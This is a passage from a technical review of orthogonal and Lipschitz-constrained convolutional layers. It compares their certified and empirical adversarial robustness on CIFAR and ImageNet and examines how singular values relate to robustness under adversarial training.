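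Layers with more outputs than inputs need a variant, which *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes. The variant splits the free matrix into a square top part $U$ and a remainder $V$, and sets $A = U - U^\top + V^\top V$. The top of the resulting matrix is $(I+A)^{-1}(I-A)$ and the rest is $-2V(I+A)^{-1}$. With one input and two outputs, this gives the column $\big(\tfrac{1-v^2}{1+v^2},\ \tfrac{-2v}{1+v^2}\big)$, which has length 1 for every $v$.

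For a convolution with $c$ input and $c$ output channels, the transform has to act on the full linear operator, not on the reshaped kernel. Trockman and Kolter use the same split by frequency as Sedghi and colleagues:

1. Pad the free kernel to the size of the image and take its Fourier transform. This gives a complex $c \times c$ matrix $B_\omega$ at each frequency $\omega$.
2. Compute $Q_\omega = (I - B_\omega + B_\omega^*)(I + B_\omega - B_\omega^*)^{-1}$, where the star means transposing and taking complex conjugates.
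3. Take the Fourier transform of the image and multiply its $c$ channel values at each frequency by $Q_\omega$.
4. Transform back.

The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, and each $Q_\omega$ preserve length, so the whole operator does too. The output is real because the matrices at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates, and the formula preserves this relation.

For example, the transform spreads the two-weight kernel $[1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2]$ across an entire wrapped signal of length 4. The kernel's gains at the four frequencies were $\sqrt2$, 1, 0 and 1. After the transform, all four are 1 in size, and the kernel is $[1/3,\ -0.47,\ 2/3,\ 0.47]$. Brau and colleagues say this spread is why such layers multiply at each frequency instead of returning to an ordinary kernel, which would be as large as the image and too slow.

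### Other orthogonal convolutions

Before the Cayley layer, *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) extended gradient-norm preservation from fully connected layers to convolutions. Its method, BCOP, composes a $k \times k$ convolution from one orthogonal matrix and $2k-2$ shifting steps, so a 3 × 3 convolution uses one matrix and four shifting steps. Each shifting step splits the channel values at every position into two perpendicular parts and moves one part by a pixel. Neither the matrix nor the shifting steps change the length of the signal.

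Orthogonal convolutions fall into separate families, and gradient descent cannot move between them. Li and colleagues prove that doubling the number of channels lets a single family represent every BCOP convolution of the original size. In *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, Singla and Feizi (2021) object that this quadruples the number of parameters and that BCOP still represents only some orthogonal convolutions.

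Their alternative, SOC, makes a kernel skew-symmetric and applies the exponential of its convolution matrix $A$, $I + A + A^2/2 + A^3/6 + \dots$, through repeated convolutions. The transpose of $\exp(A)$ is $\exp(-A)$, which is also its inverse, so the exact exponential is orthogonal. A program can compute only finitely many terms, which leaves an error, and the repeated convolutions slow down both training and prediction.

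In *LOT*, Xu, Li and Li (2022) compute the layer's weights as $W = (VV^\top)^{-1/2}V$, where $V$ is a free matrix. This keeps the singular directions of $V$ and sets all its singular values to 1. Rescaling $V$ does not change $W$, whereas in SOC a small free matrix gives a layer close to the identity. LOT approximates the inverse square root iteratively at each frequency. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that, with a common random initialization of $V$, even 50 iterations left the layer's condition number well above 1.

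Lai and colleagues' own block reflector layer, BRO, needs no approximation:

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

Here $V$ has fewer columns than rows. The matrix $W$ reverses every direction in the span of those columns and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. With $V = (1, 1)^\top$, it sends $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$ to itself. A single layer of this kind can represent only symmetric orthogonal matrices, but a stack of them can represent others. In one ten-layer network, LOT took three times as long to train as BRO, and SOC took almost six times as long to make predictions.

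Orthogonal layers now slow training less than they used to. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library that collects these layers, reports that ImageNet-scale training is about 10% slower with them than with unconstrained convolutions.

### Layers with a cap and no equality

A layer can satisfy the same Lipschitz bound with unequal singular values. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) divides each column of an unconstrained matrix by the square root of the sum of its absolute dot products with every column, including itself. For the columns $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the sums are 2 and 3, and the rescaled matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.41.

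The rule, called AOL, guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1. A rescaled column has length 1 only if it is perpendicular to all the others, so when larger weights lower the training loss, training favors perpendicular columns. Prach and Lampert report that the learned matrices are close to orthogonal, hence the name "almost-orthogonal".

The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, builds the activation into the layer:

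$$f(x) = x - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x + b),$$

where $\|\theta\|$ is the spectral norm of the free matrix. Around a given input, some units are on and the rest are off. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for the others. The layer then acts locally as $I - 2\theta^\top D\theta/\|\theta\|^2$. The eigenvalues of $\theta^\top D\theta/\|\theta\|^2$ lie between 0 and 1, so those of the whole matrix lie between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot lengthen a perturbation.

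The local singular values can be anything from 0 to 1. But if the rows of $\theta$ are orthonormal, the local matrix is orthogonal whichever units are on. Equal singular values in $\theta$ therefore allow a CPL layer to preserve the gradient's length even with ReLU.

*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) introduces SLL, which has the same form but replaces the division by $\|\theta\|^2$ with a rescaling like AOL's. Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer places the activation between two matrices taken from a single Cayley transform and bounds the Lipschitz constant of the combination.

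LiResNet takes the loosest approach and does not require a layer's singular values to be equal. It estimates each layer's spectral norm and, during training, adds a term based on the product of these norms to the scores of the wrong classes, much as Tsuzuku and colleagues did. To certify an input, it divides the margin by this product, which need not be 1.

Randomised smoothing can certify a network without any constraint on the weights, whatever their singular values. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote among the network's answers. Brau and colleagues show that the noise alone limits how fast a suitable function of the vote shares can change as the image changes. The guarantee is only probabilistic and requires many passes through the network.

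### Do orthogonal layers certify more images?

The published CIFAR-10 figures don't favour either kind of layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained without extra images. "Capped" means the method limits the Lipschitz constant without requiring orthogonality.

| Network | Kind | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | Orthogonal | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
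| SOC-20 | Orthogonal | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT-20 | Orthogonal, averaged with input | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| CPL XL | Capped | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL Large | Capped | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large | Capped | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | Capped | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet-L | Mostly orthogonal | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |

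At 36/255, CPL and SLL slightly beat the three older orthogonal networks, and AOL comes within half a point of the best of them. At 108/255, AOL leads LOT by almost 13 points, though its clean accuracy is 5.5 points lower. But the three capped networks have 5 to 13 times as many parameters as the three orthogonal ones. Training length also differs, from 200 epochs (passes through the data) for LOT-20 to 800 for LiResNet and BRONet. Meunier and colleagues note that CPL differs too much from SOC and Cayley layers for one architecture to suit all three.

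On CIFAR-100, a Sandwich network with 26 million parameters certifies more images than SOC-20, which is similar in size at 27 million, but has lower clean accuracy. The Sandwich network certifies 35.3% of images at 36/255 and 20.3% at 108/255, compared with 34.8% and 15.8% for SOC-20. Its clean accuracy is 46.3%, compared with 47.8% for SOC-20.

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) ranks six methods across many datasets. Sandwich layers had the best average rank for clean accuracy, about 2.0, compared with 3.4 for orthogonal layers. Orthogonal layers also averaged about 3.4 for certified accuracy, where they were significantly better than two of the other methods and significantly worse than two others.

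Lai and colleagues ran the most informative test. They kept LiResNet's overall design, loss function and training data, and changed only the type of convolutional layer. The CIFAR-10 networks also trained on four million synthetic images, and the CIFAR-100 networks on one million. The table again gives accuracy in per cent. "Norm penalty" is LiResNet's own layer, and Cholesky is another way to compute an orthogonal matrix.

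| Layer | Kind | Convolutional layers | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | Orthogonal | 12 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 | 49.1 |
| SOC | Orthogonal | 12 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 54.1 | 48.9 |
| Norm penalty | Capped | 12 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 54.2 | 48.9 |
| SLL | Capped | 12 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 53.3 | 47.6 |
| Cayley | Orthogonal | 6 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 | 48.7 |
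| Cholesky | Orthogonal | 6 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 65.7 | 53.3 | 47.4 |
| LOT | Orthogonal | 2 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 65.1 | 52.2 | 47.6 |

Among the networks with twelve layers, SOC scores within 0.1 points of the norm penalty at every radius on CIFAR-10. BRO scores 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than the norm penalty. The choice of the 10,000 test images alone gives each figure a standard error of about 0.4 points at 36/255, so these differences are too small to establish an advantage. On CIFAR-100 at 108/255, the norm penalty (27.6%) scores higher than BRO (27.2%). The networks with fewer layers are less informative about orthogonality, because Lai and colleagues had to shorten them to fit in memory.

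SLL's advantage at large radii also disappears when the networks have the same loss, data and number of layers. It led SOC by 11 points at a radius of 108/255 in the published figures, but trails by 0.8 points in the matched comparison. Its earlier lead therefore probably came from its training and size rather than its looser condition on the singular values.

The capped layers may have acquired equal singular values anyway, so we can't conclude that this property is useless. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) state in *LipNeXt* that AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. LiResNet writes each convolutional layer as the identity plus a learned part, so the layer's singular values are nearly equal when the learned part is small. Lai and colleagues don't report LiResNet's singular values after training. A tie between orthogonal and nearly orthogonal layers would show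 only that exactly equal singular values add little over approximately equal ones.

This tendency supports the argument from margins because it suggests that, when singular values have an upper limit, training for large margins can bring them closer together even if no constraint requires them to be equal. Such training doesn't always have this effect, as Anil and colleagues found with plain spectral normalisation.

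### When equality gives way

Two networks can both have convolutions with equal singular values and still differ in certified accuracy. Xu, Li and Li compared SOC and LOT in the same family of networks on CIFAR-10. At 5 layers, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 60.4% with SOC and 62.1% with LOT. At 40 layers, it was 59.0% with SOC and 63.5% with LOT, and clean accuracy was 72.6% and 76.8%. They attribute the gap to how SOC restricts the matrices that training can reach.

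The LOT networks also differ in a way that affects whether singular values are equal, because most of their layers output the average of their input and the orthogonal layer's output. If the orthogonal part acts locally as $Q$, the layer acts as $(I+Q)/2$. This matrix never stretches a vector, but it shrinks every direction that $Q$ rotates. For a rotation by 90 degrees, both singular values of the average are 0.71.

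Xu, Li and Li tested the averaging by itself in a 20-layer network, without the extra loss terms and activation of their main results. It raised LOT's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 62.1% to 63.5% and its clean accuracy from 77.2% to 77.9%, but made almost no difference in SOC networks. They attribute the gain to easier optimisation, since the loss of the averaged network changes more smoothly with the weights. Allowing unequal singular values helped here, although the Lipschitz bound stayed the same.

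BRONet is designed around an orthogonal layer, but it also leaves some layers non-orthogonal. Its first layer uses a norm penalty instead of an orthogonal construction. On ImageNet, six more layers use the penalty, followed by eight BRO convolutions. Lai and colleagues found that more flexible control in the early layers helped training. The last layer isn't orthogonal either, and only gives each class's weight vector a length of 1.

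### Extra data, loss functions and size

BRONet improved on LiResNet on ImageNet through three changes, which Lai and colleagues added one at a time. None of these networks used synthetic images in training.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| With the new loss | 47.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| With length-preserving pooling as well | 48.8 | 37.1 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
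| With BRO layers as well | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |

The 2.3 points gained at 36/255 come from the new loss (1.3), the BRO layers (0.5) and length-preserving pooling (0.5). The loss requires a moderate margin for every image but gives less weight to images that already have a large one, so that training can concentrate on the others. The pooling passes the gradient back at full length, as an orthogonal layer does, so one could credit norm preservation, broadly defined, with a full point. At 72/255, the BRO layers contribute a larger share, 1.1 of 2.8 points.

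On CIFAR-10, extra training data helps far more than either. Adding four million images generated by a diffusion model raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 69.8% to 78.1% and its clean accuracy from 81.0% to 87.0%. Adding the new loss and the BRO layers as well brought certified accuracy to 78.3%. But more data doesn't help at every radius. When Xu, Li and Li added 500,000 images labeled by another network, LOT-20's certified accuracy rose from 36.3% to 42.4% at 108/255 but fell from 64.3% to 62.9% at 36/255. Brau and colleagues cite a later measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

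LipNeXt shows that making a network larger can improve its certified robustness. Hu and colleagues train orthogonal matrices directly instead of computing them from unconstrained ones. Each update multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, which the first few terms of the power series approximate well. Once per epoch, a singular value decomposition resets all singular values to exactly 1.

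LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts. Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by a pixel, and rotates them back, much like a shifting step in BCOP. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of some channels. Every step preserves the length of the gradient.

(Hu and colleagues motivate the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrapped edges preserves length only if its kernel has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. This holds for kernels that are narrow compared with the image. The four-weight kernel that the Cayley transform produced above is as wide as its signal and preserves length without being a shift.)

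Without extra data, a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters certifies 71.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, 0.6 points more than the similarly sized BRONet-L. Quadrupling its size raises that figure to 73.2% and clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowers certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic images and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reaches a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. These are the highest CIFAR-10 figures among the networks compared here.

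On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reaches 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and 57.0% clean accuracy. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and two million synthetic training images, reaches 40.7% and 52.3%. LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters, but its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet with the extra data. Its clean accuracy is nearly five points higher. In a scaling test on 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The singular values were equal throughout the test, so the increase came from the network's size.

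Networks with certified robustness are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks. The ordinary wide residual network in the Parseval experiments classified 95.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85.0% for the larger LipNeXt network trained without extra data. Clean accuracy also falls as the training radius grows. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network's clean accuracy drops from 57.0% to 41.0% when Hu and colleagues train it for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255.

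Part of the loss in accuracy comes from underfitting. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it. The larger LipNeXt networks had more trouble generalising on CIFAR-10, so this may depend on network size.

### Attacks at the certified radii

Lai and colleagues also ran AutoAttack against BRONet-M, a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training or synthetic images. Its clean accuracy was 81.1%.

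| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 |
| 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 |

The network's true accuracy lies between the two columns, so its robustness is real, unlike that of the clean-trained network with an orthogonal final layer. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widens from 6 to 22 percentage points. The certificate assumes the margin falls at the fastest permitted rate all the way to the boundary, but in a network with activations it often falls more slowly.

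### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to $\ell_\infty$

An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every pixel value at once, so on CIFAR-10 the usual budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74, about twelve times the certified radius of 36/255.

Converting an $\ell_2$ guarantee to an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee divides the radius by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, and the result is too small to be useful. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 covers every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.65 steps on the 0–255 scale. Ordinary image files cannot record changes smaller than one step. For ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels, $\sqrt d$ is about 388, so the same radius covers less than a tenth of a step, and a radius of 1 covers only about 0.66 steps.

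Measured accuracy fits these figures. Under $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, BRONet-L keeps 68.8% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255. The small adversarially trained network used as a baseline for the orthogonal final layer kept 43.0% at 8/255. Interval bound propagation, which certifies against $\ell_\infty$ changes by tracking a range for every unit, gives a network with 35.3% certified accuracy at that budget, though only 48.9% clean accuracy. An attack can only overstate robust accuracy, so BRONet-L is definitely less robust at 8/255 than this certified network.

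The orthogonal networks of Xu, Li and Li did little better under a weaker attack. After 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, LOT networks had 27% to 30% accuracy. SOC networks had similar accuracy up to 30 layers, but only 11.7% at 40 layers, even though both methods are designed to produce the same singular values.

In the general certificate from Brau and colleagues' tutorial, the safe radius for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations is $M/(2L)$. Here $L$ must be the network's Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which orthogonal weights control poorly.

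## Robust networks whose singular values are unequal

Equal singular values aren't necessary for robustness. Adversarial training makes networks robust without constraining their singular values, and in one experiment on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network kept 33.7% accuracy under PGD after its trainers had removed many of its smaller singular values. Its accuracy was 35.4% without the removal, and an ordinary network's was 0%. This doesn't rule out that more even singular values would improve robustness, but in the same experiment, making them more even changed accuracy at the same attack budget by about one point at most.

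### The Jacobian and the weights

Much of the evidence on adversarially trained networks concerns the Jacobian, the matrix $J(x)$ of partial derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. A small perturbation $\delta$ moves the output by about $J(x)\,\delta$, so the largest singular value of $J(x)$ is the most that the network can stretch a small perturbation of the image $x$. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$,

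$$J(x) = W_L\,D_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1,$$

where each $D_i(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for every unit that $x$ switches on and 0 for the rest.

The weights are the same for every image, but the Jacobian is not. Take a layer with the orthogonal matrix

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

followed by ReLU. The input $(2, 1)$ switches both units on, and the Jacobian has singular values 1 and 1. The input $(1, 2)$ switches the second unit off, which leaves 1 and 0. At $(-2, -1)$ both units are off and both singular values are 0. Equal singular values in the weights can therefore produce an uneven Jacobian. The reverse also happens, since diag(2, 0.5) followed by diag(0.5, 2) has the identity as its Jacobian.

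### Adversarial training as a penalty on one singular value

In 2020, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that a version of adversarial training is equivalent to a penalty on the size of the Jacobian. Suppose the perturbations are too small to switch any unit on or off. The change in the scores is then exactly $J(x)\,\delta$, and the longest change an attacker can cause with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$ times the largest singular value of $J(x)$. Training against an attacker who maximises the length of this change therefore penalises that singular value and no other. (For an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the penalty falls on a different matrix norm.)

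The attack works like the power method for estimating a spectral norm. Each PGD step sends the perturbation forwards through $J$ and the result backwards through $J^\top$. This multiplies the part of the perturbation along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. If the singular values are 2 and 1 and the perturbation starts with equal parts in both directions, the first part is 4 times as large as the second after one step and 64 times as large after three. The theorem assumes very large attack steps, so that each step replaces the previous perturbation. According to Roth and colleagues, the similarity to the power method also explains why training on one-step attacks gives poor protection against many-step ones, because a single backward pass generally gives a poor estimate of the dominant direction.

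They tested the account on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network. For 200 random test images and their adversarial versions, they computed every singular value of the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer. The adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors and less with the lower-ranked ones. Adversarial training clearly reduced the singular values.

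Roth and colleagues also trained a network with a direct penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value, tuned so that its clean accuracy (84.6%) was close to that of an adversarially trained network (83.6%). Ordinary training gave 93.5%. Under a ten-step gradient attack, the first two networks were equally robust across the range of attack budgets, and both were far more robust than the ordinary one. A wide residual network gave the same result. Roth and colleagues report that longer attacks didn't change their conclusions, but they didn't use a gradient-free attack.

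So penalizing only the Jacobian's largest singular value can match adversarial training, at least in these tests. It is unclear whether the Jacobian's singular values also became more or less equal, because Roth and colleagues don't report its condition number. They also don't report the singular values of the weights.

In their picture, an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant around the images of each class and changes sharply in the empty space between classes, so its Jacobian is close to zero near the data. A network of square orthogonal matrices with MaxMin activations, however, has an orthogonal Jacobian at every input, so it can't flatten out around an image. It has to gain robustness by moving its decision boundary away from the images.

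Adversarial training did flatten the network around each image: the largest singular value stayed low throughout the image's neighbourhood, whereas in the ordinary network it grew large nearby. The adversarially trained network also kept more of its ReLU units in the same state when the image changed. Around random points far from any image, adversarial training did not affect how stable these states were.

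### Penalties on the largest singular value of each layer

Roth and colleagues compared their Jacobian penalty with an older one by Yoshida and Miyato, which adds up the squared spectral norms of the weight matrices. The older penalty lowered clean accuracy to 81.5% but left the Jacobian's singular values almost unchanged and gave little robustness, perhaps partly because these networks used batch normalisation, which can undo much of the effect of smaller weights by rescaling. The product of the spectral norms is also only a loose upper limit on the Jacobian's largest singular value at a real image.

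A variant of the same penalty has done somewhat better. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, leave out the last layer and penalise

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_{\max}(W_l)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. They wanted a penalty for networks that learn general features first and receive a new final layer for each later task. Their argument splits the network into a feature map $\Phi$ and a final linear layer. For an image $x$ of class $c$, any perturbation no longer than $R$ that changes the answer to class $k$ has length at least

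$$\frac{\theta_x\,\|\Phi(x)\|}{\max_{\|y-x\|\le R}\|\nabla\Phi(y)\|},$$

where $\theta_x$ is the cosine of the angle between the features and the difference of the two classes' weight vectors. Training the features can reduce the denominator, the largest singular value of the feature map's Jacobian near $x$. The product of the hidden layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on it.

A gradient step on this penalty changes only the largest singular value of each layer. With step size 0.1 and $\gamma = 1$, the values 2, 1 and 0.5 become 1.8, 1 and 0.5. The largest values become slightly more even, but the small ones do not increase.

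Yang and colleagues measured robustness as the average $\ell_2$ distance to the nearest adversarial example that a black-box attack could find. Gradient masking can't interfere with such an attack, but the attack may miss closer examples. They trained every network with ten random seeds, which few of the experiments on orthogonal weights did.

- On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty increased the average distance more than Yoshida and Miyato's version did and cost less clean accuracy.
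- An 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 gained both accuracy and distance, but about equally with either version. The distance grew mainly for images that had been closest to the decision boundary.
- In self-supervised training on CIFAR-10, where the network learns features without labels, the average gain was small.
- A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10 gained substantially when the penalty applied during the first stage. Applying it during the second stage usually reduced robustness. Clean accuracy was about 96% in every case.

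Different measurements may explain why Yoshida and Miyato's penalty produced a gain on CIFAR-10 while Roth and colleagues reported a null result. A modest increase in the smallest distances raises an average but hardly changes accuracy at a large budget, and Roth and colleagues trained against perturbations of length 1.75. The results support reducing the largest singular value, but they don't show whether equality would add anything, because neither group compared these penalties with one that also makes the remaining singular values equal.

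### Does adversarial training lower the rank?

Some researchers have argued for the opposite of equal singular values. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, claim that adversarial training produces low-rank, sparse weights and that such weights make a network more robust. They measure rank by the effective rank,

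$$\bar r(W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}.$$

Effective rank here measures how even the singular values are. It doesn't depend on the scale of the matrix, and for $n$ singular values it reaches its maximum of $\sqrt n$ exactly when they are all equal. It is 1.41 for diag(1, 1) and 1.09 for diag(1, 0.1). Claiming that low effective rank helps therefore means claiming that uneven singular values help.

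Langenberg and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 20 units on MNIST digits and a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. They used perturbations of up to 0.05 per pixel, enough to fool the normally trained networks on almost every image. Adversarial training lowered the effective rank of some weight matrices, most visibly the first matrix of the MNIST network. The reduction was slight in the convolutional network.

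A theorem about linear classifiers suggests why the first layer matters. Suppose every image lies on the first coordinate axis and the classifier adds both coordinates, with weights $(1, 1)$. At the input $(0.5, 0)$ the score is 0.5, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reduce it to zero by changing each coordinate by 0.25. Deleting the second weight doesn't change the score of any unperturbed image, but the attacker must now change the first coordinate by 0.5. The projection that deletes the second coordinate has singular values of 1 and 0. In general, projecting onto the subspace that contains the data leaves clean accuracy unchanged. It also never makes the linear classifier less robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, provided that the projection doesn't spread the weights more evenly over the inputs. MNIST fits this case well because many pixels near the border are black in almost every image.

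Penalising the sum of the singular values (the nuclear norm) and the sum of the absolute weights, without adversarial training, also made both networks harder to fool, though less so than adversarial training did. In the convolutional network, increasing the nuclear-norm penalty improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy from 89.2% to 84.0%.

The nuclear-norm penalty also shrinks the weights. A gradient step subtracts the same amount from every singular value, so a step of size 0.1 turns 2, 1 and 0.5 into 1.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The condition number rises from 4 to 4.75 while the spectral norm falls. The penalty in RobustDLRT lowers both the condition number and the spectral norm. Each penalty came with higher accuracy under attack in its own experiments, so the smaller spectral norm is a plausible common cause.

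### Raising and lowering the rank of the same network

A more direct test is to take one trained network and make its singular values more equal or less equal. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) did this during 15 extra epochs of training. Its RankMax procedure lowers every singular value above a chosen limit to that limit, and its RankMin procedure sets every value below a threshold to zero. With a limit of 1, RankMax turns singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5 into 1, 1 and 0.5, which raises the effective rank from 1.53 to 1.67, close to the maximum of 1.73. With a threshold of 0.75, RankMin turns the same values into 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the effective rank to 1.34.

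Unlike Langenberg and colleagues, who used the reshaped kernel, they applied both procedures to the full convolution operator. They then cut the resulting kernels back to their original size, so the singular values only approximately match the intended ones, but the measured effective ranks changed in the intended directions. The table gives percentage accuracy under 20-step $\ell_\infty$ PGD. "No skips" means the 18-layer residual network without its skip connections, which add a block's input to its output.

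| Training and data | Network | Budget | Unchanged | RankMax (flatter) | RankMin (lower rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | Residual | 1/255 | 31.98 | 22.01 | 31.53 |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | No skips | 1/255 | 31.34 | 18.81 | 30.37 |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-100 | Residual | 1/255 | 17.5 | 16.95 | 17.63 |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-100 | No skips | 1/255 | 13.7 | 11.74 | 13.53 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | Residual | 8/255 | 35.38 | 35.55 | 33.68 |
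| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | No skips | 8/255 | 35.95 | 36.45 | 33.97 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-100 | Residual | 8/255 | 17.81 | 16.80 | 16.64 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-100 | No skips | 8/255 | 17.62 | 17.72 | 16.77 |

With ordinary training, clipping the singular values lowered accuracy under attack in every row, by 10 to 12.5 points on CIFAR-10. This is a problem for the proposal, because clipping should help both by lowering the largest singular value and by making the rest more nearly equal. One possible explanation is that batch normalisation restored the overall scale, so clipping in effect strengthened directions that training had kept weak. Another is that clipping made the scores smaller and so gave PGD more useful gradients. Testing with AutoAttack could have distinguished between these explanations, but it did not yet exist. Under attacks of size 8/255, all the ordinarily trained residual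 networks had almost no accuracy.

With adversarial training, RankMax changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.5 points, and RankMin lowered it by 0.9 to 2.0 points. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that rank has little or no influence on robustness. The figures fit that conclusion, though low rank did slightly worse. Goldblum and colleagues report only one figure per setting, so the RankMax differences may be due to chance. RankMax also didn't make the singular values exactly equal, and it acted only at the end of training, so a network with even singular values from the start could behave differently.

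The two groups disagree partly because they reduced rank in different places. Langenberg and colleagues saw the clearest effect in the first layer of a tiny network, where low rank can remove input directions that contain no information. Goldblum and colleagues changed layers throughout a much larger network. The size of the singular values also matters. In the compressed networks that CondLR was designed to repair, the remaining singular values were very large, whereas the nuclear-norm penalty made all the singular values smaller. Low rank can therefore accompany either a gain or a loss in robustness, depending on how the spectral norm (the largest singular value) changes.

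### Low-rank activations and low-rank data

The rank of a layer's activations is separate from the rank of its weights. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) train a network so that the activations of a chosen layer lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. During training, they also learn a low-rank matrix and penalise the difference between each activation vector and the product of the matrix with that vector. A second penalty keeps the activation vectors near length 1, because otherwise the network could minimise the first penalty by shrinking them to zero.

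On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 31.0% to 78.5%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 95.4%. Most of this gain is not real robustness. A black-box attack with the same budget reduced the network's accuracy to 56.8%. At 20/255, accuracy was 76.6% under PGD and 20.6% under the black-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks outperforming white-box attacks such as PGD as a symptom of gradient masking.

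The 18-layer network doesn't show that symptom. Its accuracy rose from 26.7% to 31.3% with one low-rank layer and to 37.6% with two. But the attack seems weak, because Goldblum and colleagues' ordinary 18-layer network had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD at the same budget. Going from 7 to 20 steps also cut the baseline accuracy in Sanyal and colleagues' test from 40.9% to 26.7%, so more steps would probably have cut it further.

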